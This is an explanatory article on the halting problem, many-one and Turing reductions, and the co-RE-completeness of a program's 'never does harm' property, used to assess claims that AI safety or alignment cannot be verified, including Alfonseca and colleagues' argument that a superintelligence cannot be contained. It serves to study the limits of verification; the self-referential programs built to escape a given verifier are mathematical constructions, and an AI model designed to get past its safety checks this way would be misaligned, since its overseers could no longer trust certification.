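# Reductions from the halting problem and the claim that AI alignment cannot be verified

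## Halting, looping and what it means to decide a question about programs

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which problems an algorithm can solve given unlimited time and memory. Its best-known theorem is that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Since 2016, several researchers have used this theorem to argue that no procedure can verify that an AI system is safe, or that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intend. Their proofs work by reduction, which shows that a solution to a new problem would also solve one already known to be unsolvable.

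The theorem is about tasks like that of a regulator who wants one tool for approving software. An applicant submits the text of any program, together with the input on which it will run. In finite time, the tool must always display the correct answer: "yes" if the program will ever emit a certain forbidden string, such as a missile launch code, and "no" if it never will. Running the program in isolation and watching it is not enough, because a program that has been harmless for a year may emit the string the next day.

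Before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that almost exactly this tool could not exist. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) showed that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and determine whether that machine ever prints a given symbol. The regulator's request is the same, except that it concerns a string instead of a symbol.

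### Turing machines and programs as data

To prove that no procedure exists for a task, one first needs a definition of "procedure". Turing's is a machine with finitely many internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square. Its current state and the square's contents determine which symbol it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The program is the finite list of these rules. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses two states to print 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first state the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second; in the second it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. Modern versions of the definition add a state that ends the run.

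The definition is deliberately unrealistic in setting no limit on tape or time. If a Turing machine cannot do a task, giving a computer more memory or time will not help. Some tasks that a Turing machine can do, however, would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that the definition captures everything one would ordinarily call an algorithm. Nobody can strictly prove it, since it equates an informal notion with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample, and the definitions that other logicians proposed independently turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. For the purposes of the theorem, a program in Python or C is as good as a Turing machine.

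A program is a finite list of rules, so one can write it as a string of letters and turn the letters into digits. Turing's first example, a four-state machine that prints 0101… forever, becomes a 47-digit number. One machine can therefore take the description of another as input. Turing's universal machine starts with such a description on its tape and reproduces, step by step, what the other machine would do, recording the run on the same tape as the program. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019) accordingly treats universality as the property of a general-purpose computer, a single device that can do the work of all the others when given the right program.

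A program can take its own text as input, and programmers have found a use for this. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Undecidability*, Michael Sipser gives the example of an optimising compiler for the language C that was itself written in C. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code and got a faster compiler.

### The program that does the opposite

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of each member of an infinite set of inputs, such as all programs. "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem about the whole numbers. A decision problem is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the right answer on every input. Primality is decidable because an algorithm can try every smaller number greater than 1 as a divisor, though this is slow.

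The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Its complement, the looping problem, is to determine whether the program runs forever. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an algorithm that decides one problem gives an algorithm that decides the other. The usual proof that no such algorithm exists takes four steps.

1. Suppose that there is a decider H. For any program p and input x, the computation H(p, x) finishes and outputs "stops" if p would stop on x, and "loops" if p would run for ever on x.
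2. Use H as a component of a new program q, whose input is the text of a program p. First q computes H(p, p), the prediction of what p does when its input is its own text. If the prediction is "stops", q enters an endless loop. If the prediction is "loops", q stops at once.
3. Since q is a program, it has a text too. Run q on that text. The first thing q now computes is H(q, q), which is a prediction about this very run.
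4. If H(q, q) is "stops", q loops and the prediction is false. If H(q, q) is "loops", q stops and the prediction is again false. H has no third output, so H is not a decider after all.

The proof does not depend on how H works. H could be a theorem prover, a neural network or a brute-force search on hardware not yet built. As long as it is an algorithm, it can be used as a part of q. Logicians call the method diagonalisation, and Sipser illustrates the name with a table. Each row represents a machine, each column represents the description of a machine, and each cell records what the row's machine does with the column's description. The contrary program reverses every entry on the diagonal. Its own row crosses the diagonal at a cell whose entry would have to be the opposite of itself.

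The regulator's tool fails in the same way. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a version of the argument for printing instead of stopping, and it applies directly here. The program that defeats the tool takes the text of a program p and, without emitting anything, runs the tool on p with p's own text as input. It then emits the forbidden string if the tool's output is "no", and stops without emitting it if the output is "yes". When this program runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what the tool predicts, so either verdict is wrong.

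Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing's paper contains neither the four-step proof that textbooks commonly credit to him nor the word "halt". Turing's machines compute the infinite digit sequences of real numbers, so a machine that stops has failed to produce all the digits. The contrary-program proof appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" comes from a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

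Turing first proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine goes on printing digits forever. He knew that a contrary machine would prove this, but worried that such a proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he described a machine that copies digits instead of contradicting them. It goes through all machine descriptions in order, tests each with the supposed decider, and prints the nth digit of the nth machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own description. The decider would be wrong to fail it, because with a working decider, it never gets stuck. But if the decider passes it, it gets stuck, because it has to work out its next digit by first working out that same digit. Turing derived the theorem about printing a given symbol from this one.

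A decider for whether a program ever prints a given symbol could also decide whether a program halts, and vice versa, because one can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it stops, or to stop as soon as it prints one. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is fair to say Turing "essentially proved" that the halting problem is undecidable.

### Confirming one answer: RE and co-RE

An undecidable problem may still be half solvable. An observer can test whether a program stops on a given input by running it on the universal machine. If the program stops, the observer sees it stop. Until then, however long it has run, the observer cannot tell whether it will stop later. This procedure confirms every true "yes" in finite time and never confirms a false one, but when the answer is "no", it may run for ever without output.

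RE, short for "recursively enumerable", is the class of decision problems whose "yes" cases can all be confirmed in finite time by a single procedure. The class co-RE contains the problems whose "no" cases can all be confirmed this way. Simulating a program until it stops confirms that it halts, which is a "yes" case of the halting problem and a "no" case of the looping problem. The halting problem is therefore in RE, and the looping problem is in co-RE.

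A monitor that keeps a full record of a machine's run can detect some endless runs. If the machine returns to the same state, at the same place on the tape, with the same symbols everywhere, it must repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty lies with endless runs that never repeat. Their example is a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints one more digit for each new pair it finds. If there were no more pairs to find, the program would go on testing larger and larger numbers without ever repeating itself or printing again. At any moment, its record would look much like that of a program about to find the next pair.

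No method can confirm every endless run, because halting is undecidable and any problem in both RE and co-RE is decidable. To see why the second claim holds, suppose one procedure confirms the "yes" cases and another confirms the "no" cases. We can decide the problem by running both on the same input, alternating one step of each. Every input is either a "yes" or a "no" case, so one of the procedures must eventually finish, and its output is correct. The steps must alternate because the first procedure might run forever on a "no" input, and the second would then never start.

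If the looping problem were in RE, it would be decidable, because it is already in co-RE. The halting problem would then be decidable too, which the four-step proof rules out. The looping problem is therefore outside RE, so no procedure confirms all the true cases of "this program runs for ever". Sipser uses the same argument in his lecture for a closely related problem, whether a machine accepts its input.

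The two problems are therefore equally undecidable, but they differ in which answer a finite run can settle. This difference matters to a regulator who hopes to conclude that "this program never emits the string", because that claim, like "this program runs for ever", is about an endless future.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a tool that examines programs and certifies some of them as safe, where "safe" may stand for any fixed property of programs. It is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon present soundness and completeness as opposite directions of one implication between being certified and having the property. Neither is useful alone, because a verifier can be sound by certifying nothing or complete by certifying everything.

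"Sound" and "complete" swap meanings when a tool's purpose is to find bugs, as Kalhauge points out in *Introduction*, a course text from the Technical University of Denmark. A sound verifier never certifies a faulty program, so if one reads each refusal as a bug report, the same tool is a complete bug-finder. A vendor's claim that a tool is "sound" means little until one knows whether its positive output is "safe" or "bug found".

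A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program is a decider for safety, so if safety is undecidable, every verifier must lack at least one of these three properties. Giving up termination makes an exact verifier, one that is both sound and complete, possible only if the safety property is in RE. If "safe" meant "eventually stops", for instance, the verifier could run each program and certify it when it stopped. For a property outside RE, no verifier is exact, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe programs. The Oregon notes therefore overstate the options when they describe a designer as free to choose any two of automatic, terminating and exact.

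The contrary program shows that every sound verifier fails to certify some program that runs for ever. Let V be any sound verifier that certifies programs as running for ever, where V may give up or never finish on hard cases. Let q be a program that takes the text of a program p, runs V on p with p's own text as input, stops if V certifies that p runs for ever, and otherwise loops. Now suppose q is run on its own text. If V certified this run as endless, q would stop and the certificate would be false, which soundness forbids. So V does not certify the run, and q runs for ever. Anyone who trusts V to be sound can therefore conclude that q never stops on this input, although V cannot certify it. Adding this case to V by hand makes a new verifier, and the same construction yields a new program that it cannot certify.

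## How a reduction works and what it must preserve

A contrary program refutes deciders for only one question, so proving another question undecidable from scratch would require a new contrary program. A reduction avoids this by converting every instance of a problem already known to be undecidable into an instance of the new problem.

### Many-one reductions

It helps to treat a decision problem as a set, namely the set of inputs whose answer is "yes". A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B is a function f that meets two requirements. It is total and computable, which means that a single algorithm accepts any input x and always finishes with an output f(x). And for every x,

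x ∈ A if and only if f(x) ∈ B.

A many-one reduction from A to B is a function that maps "yes" instances of A to "yes" instances of B, and "no" instances to "no" instances. It is called many-one because it may send many instances of A to the same instance of B. Its outputs may cover only a small part of B. For example, f(n) = n + 1 reduces "is n odd?" to "is n even?".

If an algorithm D decides B, we can decide whether x is in A by computing f(x), running D on the result and outputting D's answer. Computing f(x) takes finite time because f is total and computable, D halts because it is a decider, and the answer is correct because x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. So A is decidable if B is, which means that if A is undecidable, B must be too. *Tool-Assisted Learning of Computational Reductions* (Kneisel, Radtke and colleagues, 2024) describes A as "at most as hard" as B.

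Reductions also compose. If f reduces A to B and g reduces B to C, then computing g(f(x)) reduces A to C, so a proof may start from any problem already known to be undecidable. The definition doesn't limit how long f may take. Complexity theorists, who care about practical running time, also require f to run in polynomial time.

### The wrapper program

The reduction from halting to safety uses a wrapper program. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used one in their 2021 argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence. For any program T and input x, the wrapper W(T, x) has four lines.

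1. Hold the text of T and the input x as constants, and ignore any input that arrives from outside.
2. Simulate T on x, one step at a time, in private memory. Keep anything T would print in that memory and send nothing out.
3. If the simulation reaches the end of T's run, emit the forbidden string.
4. Stop.

The reduction is the function f that takes T and x and outputs the text of W(T, x). W runs a simulation that may never end, but f only pastes T and x into a template as text, so it finishes quickly even if T would run forever.

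W(T, x) reaches line 3 if and only if T halts on x. Because W(T, x) ignores its own input, it emits the string on every input or on none. So W(T, x) has the never-harm property, meaning it never performs a forbidden act on any input, if and only if T runs forever on x. A decider for that property would also decide the looping problem, which is undecidable.

The wrapper's behavior depends on the program inside it. Let T be a machine that prints 0, prints 1, prints 0 and stops. W simulates three steps, detects that T has stopped and emits the string. This wrapper is unsafe, and anyone can confirm that by running it briefly.

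Now let T be the two-state machine from the Stanford Encyclopedia that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. The wrapper W silently simulates T forever, so it is safe. A reader can prove this from T's two rules, neither of which halts the machine. The never-harm property can therefore be undecidable even though many cases, both safe and harmful, are easy to decide.

For a hard case, let T search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim from 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. T checks the even numbers in order, finding 2 + 2 for 4, 3 + 3 for 6, 3 + 5 for 8, and so on. It stops if it reaches an even number that no two smaller primes add up to. So T runs forever, and the wrapper around it is safe, exactly if the conjecture is true. A proof that this wrapper is safe would therefore also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

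*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine that runs the search program with only 25 states. A proof checked in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof), shows that the construction is correct. An earlier design had 27 states, and Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, announced a Lean proof that it halts if and only if the conjecture is false. According to the notes to the software project *goldbach tm*, the count fell to 25 because two of the states turned out to be the same and a further optimisation removed another.

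Running the wrapper is unlikely to settle the matter. A computer search cited in *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026) verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this version, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A wrapper around a search for counterexamples to the weaker version is therefore safe. The original conjecture was still open at the time.

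The same recipe works for any claim of the form "every n has property P", provided that a computer can check P for each n in finite time. Blanchard and colleagues give another example, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Its machine has 744 states and halts exactly if the hypothesis is false. Nobody knew whether a wrapper around this machine was safe until November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. The wrapper will therefore never emit the string. The undecidability theorem allows for such successes, since it rules out only a single algorithm that is right about every wrapper.

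### What can go wrong

Small changes to the wrapper proof can produce arguments that look equally convincing but prove nothing. The easiest part to break is the requirement that the wrapper does harm if and only if T stops. Suppose someone limits the simulation to a million steps so that the wrapper always finishes. The new wrapper emits the string if T stops within the limit and otherwise ends without emitting it. If this wrapper does harm, then T stops, but the converse is false, because a T that stops after a million and one steps yields a harmless wrapper. A verifier can classify all these wrappers correctly by running each one to its end, but this doesn't determine whether a program still running at the limit would stop later.

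The other half of the equivalence is equally useless on its own. Suppose f ignores T and always outputs a program that emits the string immediately. Then "if T stops, the output does harm" is true for every T, because the output always does harm. A verifier can classify all these outputs correctly by always answering "unsafe".

In a second group of broken proofs, the equivalence holds but no algorithm can compute f. Define f(T, x) to be 4 if T stops on x, and 3 if it does not. Then T stops on x if and only if f(T, x) is even. If this were a reduction, "is n even?" would be undecidable, which is absurd. Computing f requires already knowing whether T stops on x, so all of the difficulty comes from computing f rather than from checking whether a number is even. The genuine wrapper avoids this error because its text follows the same template whether or not T stops.

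Written proofs usually cover the claim that f is computable in half a sentence. Proof assistants make it harder to assert this without justification. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020) presents a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The proof relies on the fact that every function definable in Coq's constructive type theory is computable. The function that outputs 4 or 3 has no such definition, so the false reduction cannot be constructed.

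The direction of a reduction causes the most trouble, perhaps because the wrong direction feels natural. Proving that harm is undecidable requires reducing the halting problem to the question of harm, but the following argument does the reverse. Given a program p that may emit the forbidden string, we build a program p′ that runs p, stops as soon as p emits the string, and otherwise never stops. Then p does harm if and only if p′ stops. The argument wrongly concludes that harm is undecidable because the halting problem is.

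The argument is correct up to its last sentence, whose conclusion is true but does not follow. The argument reduces detecting harm to the halting problem, which shows that someone who could solve the halting problem could also detect harm, but does not rule out an easier way to detect it. Proving that detecting harm is hard requires reducing the halting problem to it.

The error is easy to see with a simple problem, such as the earlier question of whether n is even, because every decidable problem reduces to halting. Let f(n) be a program that stops at once if n is even and loops if n is odd. An algorithm can compute f by looking at the last digit of n, and n is even if and only if f(n) stops. This is a correct many-one reduction to an undecidable problem, but evenness is as easy to decide as before. To reduce any other decidable problem to halting, an algorithm can run the problem's decider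 on the input, then output a program that stops if the answer is yes or loops if it is no. Reductions to halting are still useful for placing an upper limit on a problem's difficulty.

The proof also fails without the word "silently". Suppose the wrapper runs T directly, with access to the outside world, and then emits the forbidden string. Let T be a program that emits the forbidden string in its first step and then loops forever. T never halts, so the reduction requires its wrapper to be safe, but the wrapper still emits the string. A verifier that correctly rejects this wrapper has not detected a halting program, so the wrapper being unsafe is no longer equivalent to T halting. The simulation has to confine T so that the only forbidden act is the one on line 3. This is easy with Turing machines, because a simulator can record T's symbols in its own code. Hamkins and Nenu describe a conversion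 in which a program prints a special symbol just before it stops. That conversion needs the same precaution, so the symbol must be one that the original program never prints.

Whether confinement works also depends on what counts as harm. It works if harm means sending a certain message or command. If harm also included using a great deal of electricity, a wrapper around an endless computation would do harm just by running. The looping cases would then be unsafe, and the reduction would need a different construction.

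Finally, the outputs of f must belong to the class of systems that the conclusion is about. Suppose a manufacturer's industrial controllers all shut down after at most a million steps. The never-harm property is decidable for these controllers, at least in principle, because a run of a million steps can read at most a million symbols of input, so a verifier could try all the finitely many possible runs. The property's undecidability for programs in general doesn't show that the controllers can't be verified, because the reduction relies on programs outside this class. If T runs forever, W(T, x) does too, so it is not one of these controllers.

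Restricting attention to a narrow class of programs does not make the never-harm property decidable if programs in that class can still run the simulation. Take programs that play competent chess for as long as anyone supplies moves. Given T and x, the reduction produces a chess program that also simulates T on x, advancing the hidden simulation by one step after each move and emitting the forbidden string if the simulation ends. Every such program plays competent chess, and it is safe exactly if T runs forever on x. The never-harm property is therefore undecidable even for chess programs of this kind. The reduction alone does not establish whether real AI systems form a class more like the controllers or more like the chess programs, so that requires a separate premise.

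### Turing reductions and the two sides of undecidability

A many-one reduction from A to B allows one query to a solver for B, and the reduction must return the solver's answer unchanged. A Turing reduction from A to B is an algorithm for A that can make any number of queries to a solver for B, base later queries on earlier answers, and use the answers freely. For example, one can decide whether exactly one of two programs halts by querying a halting solver about each and comparing the answers. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction.

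Turing reductions preserve decidability. If B has an algorithm, replacing each call to the solver with that algorithm gives an algorithm for A. So a Turing reduction from halting is enough to prove that a safety property is undecidable. The reduction builds W(T, x), uses the solver to check whether it is safe, and reverses the answer to determine whether T halts on x.

Reversing the answer preserves decidability, but it erases the difference between RE, whose problems have confirmable "yes" cases, and co-RE, whose problems have confirmable "no" cases. Halting and looping each Turing-reduce to the other by asking one question and swapping "yes" and "no", so the two problems are equally hard under Turing reductions, even though halting is in RE and looping is not.

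Many-one reductions keep this difference. Suppose f is a many-one reduction from A to B, and some procedure confirms every "yes" case of B. Then we can confirm any "yes" case x of A by computing f(x) and running the procedure on it. So if B is in RE, A is too, and the same argument with "no" cases shows that if B is in co-RE, so is A. No many-one reduction from halting to looping exists, because looping is in co-RE, and such a reduction would put halting in both classes and make it decidable.

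Proving that no procedure can confirm safety, even one allowed to run forever on unsafe programs, requires a many-one reduction from looping to safety. The wrapper provides one, because T runs forever on x if and only if W(T, x) is safe. If a procedure could confirm the safety of every safe program, we could confirm that T runs forever on x by building W(T, x) and running the procedure on it. The looping problem would then be in RE, but it is not.

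A Turing reduction from looping would not support the same conclusion. For example, looping Turing-reduces to the question "does this program ever emit the forbidden string?", since one can build the wrapper, ask whether it ever emits the string and reverse the answer. But one can confirm every "yes" case of this question by running the program until the string appears. A paper that uses only a Turing reduction, or does not make clear which kind of reduction it uses, shows that a problem is undecidable but not which of its answers cannot always be confirmed.

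The wrapper also shows that safety is at least as hard to decide as every problem in co-RE. Let C be any problem in that class, and let N be a procedure that confirms its "no" cases. For an input y, let T be a program that runs N on y and stops only if N confirms a "no". T runs forever exactly when the answer for y is "yes", so C reduces to looping. Composing this reduction with the wrapper reduces C to safety. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Looping is complete for co-RE, and the never-harm property is hard for co-RE.

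### Mistakes in practice and machine-checked proofs

Most evidence about the mistakes people make with reductions comes from university courses, often ones on NP-completeness. A problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Proofs of NP-completeness use polynomial-time reductions, but they have the same logical structure as the wrapper proof, so people can make the same mistakes in both.

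*Iteratively Intervening with the “Most Difficult” Topics* (Enström and Kann, 2014) describes an algorithms course that about 150 students take each year at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Some students handed in "proofs" with the reduction in the wrong direction, from the new problem to the known hard one. Others, asked to show that a problem is hard, wrote an exhaustive search that solved it. The teachers responded with an exercise in which students program a reduction and an automatic grader runs it on secret test cases. If the program fails, the grader reports whether a "yes" instance became a "no" instance or the reverse, which directly tests the two halves of the equivalence. Enström and Kann had the impression that reductions in the wrong direction became rarer afterwards. They give no error rate for each type of mistake, and their list of errors was incomplete because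 teaching assistants could stop filling in the grading form once they found a fatal one.

The closest available measure of how often students misuse reductions is the first-attempt pass rate on the course's complexity homework. Crescenzi, Enström and Kann (2013) report in *From Theory to Practice* that 73% passed in the year before they changed the teaching, 73% in the first year of the changes (about 140 students) and 87% in the second (about 150). The homework tested more than reductions, and the course had no control group, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many students misuse reductions and how much the new exercises helped. The teachers at KTH and the University of Florence saw students struggle to find a reduction, prove it correct and state what its existence implies. Students who confuse the direction of a reduction can draw the wrong conclusion from it even when f itself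 is correct.

Other studies looked for the causes. Armoni, Gal-Ezer and Hazzan (2006), in *Reductive thinking in undergraduate CS courses*, studied 28 students and found that the first-years hardly ever used reductions. Many students of all levels were uneasy about treating the solver for the other problem as a black box, and tried to open it. This is especially unhelpful in an undecidability proof, because the solver does not exist. Gal-Ezer and Trakhtenbrot (2016), in *Identification and addressing reduction-related misconceptions*, trace most errors to the false rule of thumb that a bigger set or problem is harder to solve. Sets of programs provide a counterexample. The set of all valid program texts is decidable, since a compiler can check the syntax. The smaller set of programs that stop on a blank input is undecidable, but a still smaller set containing just one of them is decidable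 again.

Software cannot catch all of these mistakes. Kneisel and colleagues note that checking whether a proposed function is a reduction from A to B is undecidable in general, even if the function must run in polynomial time. Their teaching tool therefore accepts only a few restricted types of reduction between graph problems, for which researchers have worked out exactly when a construction is correct. About 175 students used the tool in a course at Ruhr University Bochum.

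A proof assistant can do more because a person supplies a proof along with the reduction, and checking a finished formal proof is routine. The largest effort for undecidability is the Coq Library of Undecidability Proofs. *Verification of PCP-Related Computational Reductions in Coq* (2017) describes early work towards such a library. *Constructive Many-one Reduction from the Halting Problem to Semi-unification (Extended Version)* (2022) adds a long chain of many-one reductions from Turing machine halting, through simpler machines that have only counters for memory, to semi-unification, a problem about matching symbolic expressions. *A certifying extraction with time bounds from Coq to call-by-value λ-calculus* (2019) reports that all the problems then in the library reduced to one another, so they were all in RE, like halting. The never-harm property is not in RE, so it has no many-one reduction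 to any of them.

Most published reductions have not been machine-checked. In *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) found that 475 of 4,795 theoretical computer science papers from 2025 announced a new hardness or completeness result. Authors almost always prove such results by reduction, but almost never formalise the proofs. Senellart and Gnatenko's library contains 73 machine-checked completeness proofs, including a proof that deciding whether a given logical sentence is true in some finite structure is RE-complete.

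Machine-checking a reduction establishes only its formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this by deliberately misstating Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The misstated version used subtraction that cannot go below zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a valid pair for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof-checking programs tested accepted the proof. A proof assistant could likewise certify that the wrapper W(T, x) emits a particular string if and only if T halts, but people would still have to judge whether emitting that string is an adequate definition of harm.

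## Why "never does harm" can be refuted but not confirmed

The wrapper reduction shows that the never-harm property is at least as hard to decide as every problem in co-RE, but not that the property itself belongs to co-RE. Membership requires a single procedure that confirms every "no" case, meaning every program that does harm on some input at some time.

### Finding every violation

A tester can find any violation by running the program in rounds instead of finishing one input before starting the next. Otherwise, if the program ran forever on the first input without doing harm, the tester would never reach the second, on which it might emit the forbidden string. In round k, the tester runs the program on the first k inputs for k steps each, and stops if the program performs the forbidden act. If the program does harm only on its 40th input, at step 9,000, the tester finds this in round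 9,000. Every violation has an input number and a step number, so some round reaches both, but if the program is safe, the rounds go on forever.

An input can have any finite length, even that of a year's conversation, because the tester can list all finite strings in order of length. The method also works for a program that keeps receiving input for as long as it runs. Any harmful act happens after finitely many steps, when the program has read only a finite part of its input, so the tester needs to try only finite beginnings of the input.

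To put this in symbols, let B(p, n, t) mean that program p, run on input n, performs the forbidden act within t steps. Anyone can decide B by running p for t steps. Then

p is safe if and only if, for all n and all t, B(p, n, t) is false.

The property is therefore in co-RE, and because it is also co-RE-hard, it is co-RE-complete. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the same result for programs that run on one fixed input. Allowing every input does not make the problem harder in this sense, because the rounds search through inputs and steps together.

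### What completeness adds to undecidability

The wrapper reduction rules out a verifier that never approves an unsafe program and, given unlimited time, approves every safe one. Undecidability alone would not rule this out. A computer can print a list that eventually includes every unsafe program and never includes a safe one. In round k, it runs the first k programs on the first k inputs for k steps each and prints those that do harm. No computer can print a list that does the same for safe programs, because the verifier ruled out above could then work by waiting for a program to appear on the list.

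Making the developer supply the evidence does not help. Suppose a regulator accepts as a certificate any finite document, such as a proof or an audit report, that passes an algorithmic check, and the check never passes an unsafe program. If every safe program had a certificate, a verifier could find it by trying all finite strings. Pérez-Acle uses this argument to show that checkable certificates can cover exactly those sets of programs whose members a single procedure can confirm. No procedure can confirm every safe program, so some safe programs have no acceptable certificate. Every unsafe program, however, has a certificate of its danger, consisting of an input and the number of the step at which the program does harm.

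A regulator also cannot handle the safe programs that a sound verifier misses by listing them as exceptions. If the verifier missed only finitely many, adding that list would make it complete as well as sound. No verifier is both, so every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs.

### A program that searches for a proof of its own safety

For a given verifier, one can write a safe program that it fails to certify. Let F be a formal proof system whose proofs an algorithm can check, and suppose F is sound, meaning that everything provable in F about programs is true. The program S first produces its own text. It then checks whether each finite string, in order of length, is a proof in F that the program with this text never performs the forbidden act. If S finds such a proof, it performs the forbidden act. Otherwise it keeps searching.

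If F contained a proof that S is safe, S would find it and do harm. The proof would then have a false conclusion, which is impossible because F is sound. So F contains no such proof, and S searches forever and is safe. The same argument applies to any sound verifier, including one that does not use formal logic.

S can refer to its own text by reconstructing it from a template. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. The template has one blank and reads roughly: "Let z be the text ___. Fill the blank in z with a quotation of z, and call the result *me*. Now search for a proof that *me* is safe." We make S by filling the blank with a quotation of the template, in which the blank is still empty. When S runs, z is the template, so filling the blank in z with a quotation of z produces exactly the text of S.

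The same method works for any task. The EECS 70 course notes *Self-Reference and Uncomputability* state the general result, known as the recursion theorem. For any program P(x, y), there is a program Q(x) that behaves exactly as P(x, y) does when y is the text of Q.

A mathematician can prove in a few lines that S is safe, but F cannot. The mathematician assumes that F is sound, or at least consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is enough to show that F does not certify S. If F proved that S was safe, S would do harm after finitely many steps. F could then prove that S does harm by reproducing those steps, so F would be inconsistent.

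If F is strong enough to reason about programs in this way, it can carry out this argument itself and prove "if F is consistent, S is safe". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that S is safe, which it cannot do if it is consistent. defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* uses a similar program to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no such consistent system proves its own consistency. Adding the consistency of F as an axiom gives a stronger system that does prove S safe, but that system has its own version of S, which it cannot prove safe.

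A consistent system need not be sound, and an unsound one might "prove" that S does harm when it does not. In a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Amit Sahai described a program that deals with this case. The program searches for proofs about whether it will halt, and does the opposite of whatever it finds proved. A safety version does harm if it first finds a proof that it is safe, and stops harmlessly if it first finds a proof that it is unsafe. A consistent system strong enough to reproduce finite runs cannot prove that this program is safe or that it is unsafe.

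Pérez-Acle showed that these programs need only be a fixed amount longer than the verifiers that fail to certify them, and built one for each of four simple verifiers. One verifier certified any program whose text did not contain the forbidden operation. The verifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the code around them added 938 to 949 characters. None of the verifiers certified the program written against it, and none of the programs did harm in 100,000 steps.

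bbchallenge's *Logical independence* lists Turing machines that cannot be proved either to halt or to run forever in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics, assuming that ZF is consistent. Adam Yedidia and Aaronson's machine of May 2016 had 7,910 states. On 19 October 2026 Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT, reduced this to 230. Such a machine must run forever, because if it halted, one could prove this in ZF by writing out its run. A wrapper around it is therefore safe, but its safety cannot be proved in ZF. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one about Goldbach's conjecture, where a proof may exist that nobody has found.

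### How the class depends on the definition of alignment

"Never performs a forbidden act" is one definition of good behavior, and others can be harder to check. Logicians measure this difficulty with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the pattern of "for all" and "there exists" in their definitions. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, give the standard definition. A problem is in Σ1 if its "yes" cases have the form "there exists y such that R", where an algorithm can decide R, and in Π1 if they have the form "for all y, R". Σ1 and Π1 are also called RE and co-RE. Σ2 has the form "there exists y such that for all z, R", and Π2 has the form "for all y there exists z such that R". Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row count as one, so "for all n and all t" is still Π1.

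For a problem that is complete for Σ2 or Π2, no procedure can confirm all the "yes" cases or all the "no" cases. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not be enough to decide it.

**An approved answer on every input.** Suppose an algorithm can check whether an answer is on an approved list. A program meets this requirement if for every input n there is a time t by which it has given an approved answer, so the requirement is in Π2. It is also hard for Π2. Take any problem whose "yes" cases have the form "for all n there exists m such that Q(x, n, m)", where an algorithm can check Q. Given x, write a program that on input n tries m = 0, 1, 2, ... until Q holds, then gives an approved answer. This program answers every input if and only if x is a "yes" case. For example, a program that on input n searches for the nth pair of twin primes before answering will answer every input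 only if there are infinitely many such pairs. Waiting a year without an answer does not show that a program fails the requirement, because it may still answer later.

Pérez-Acle shows that a confidentiality requirement is also Π2-complete. A program receives a secret bit, and its published output must be the same for both values of the bit, ignoring timing. This holds if for every item published in one run there is a time by which the other run has published the same item in the same position. The hardness proof converts any program p into a new program that publishes zeros forever if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the new program simulates p on each input in turn and publishes a zero after each approved answer. The two outputs match if and only if p answers every input.

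The requirement that a program do harm on at most finitely many inputs is more lenient than never-harm but harder to check. It holds if there is a number N such that, for every input n beyond N and every time t, the program has done no harm on input n by time t, which puts it in Σ2. No finite number of harmful runs can refute it, because the requirement allows finitely many failures.

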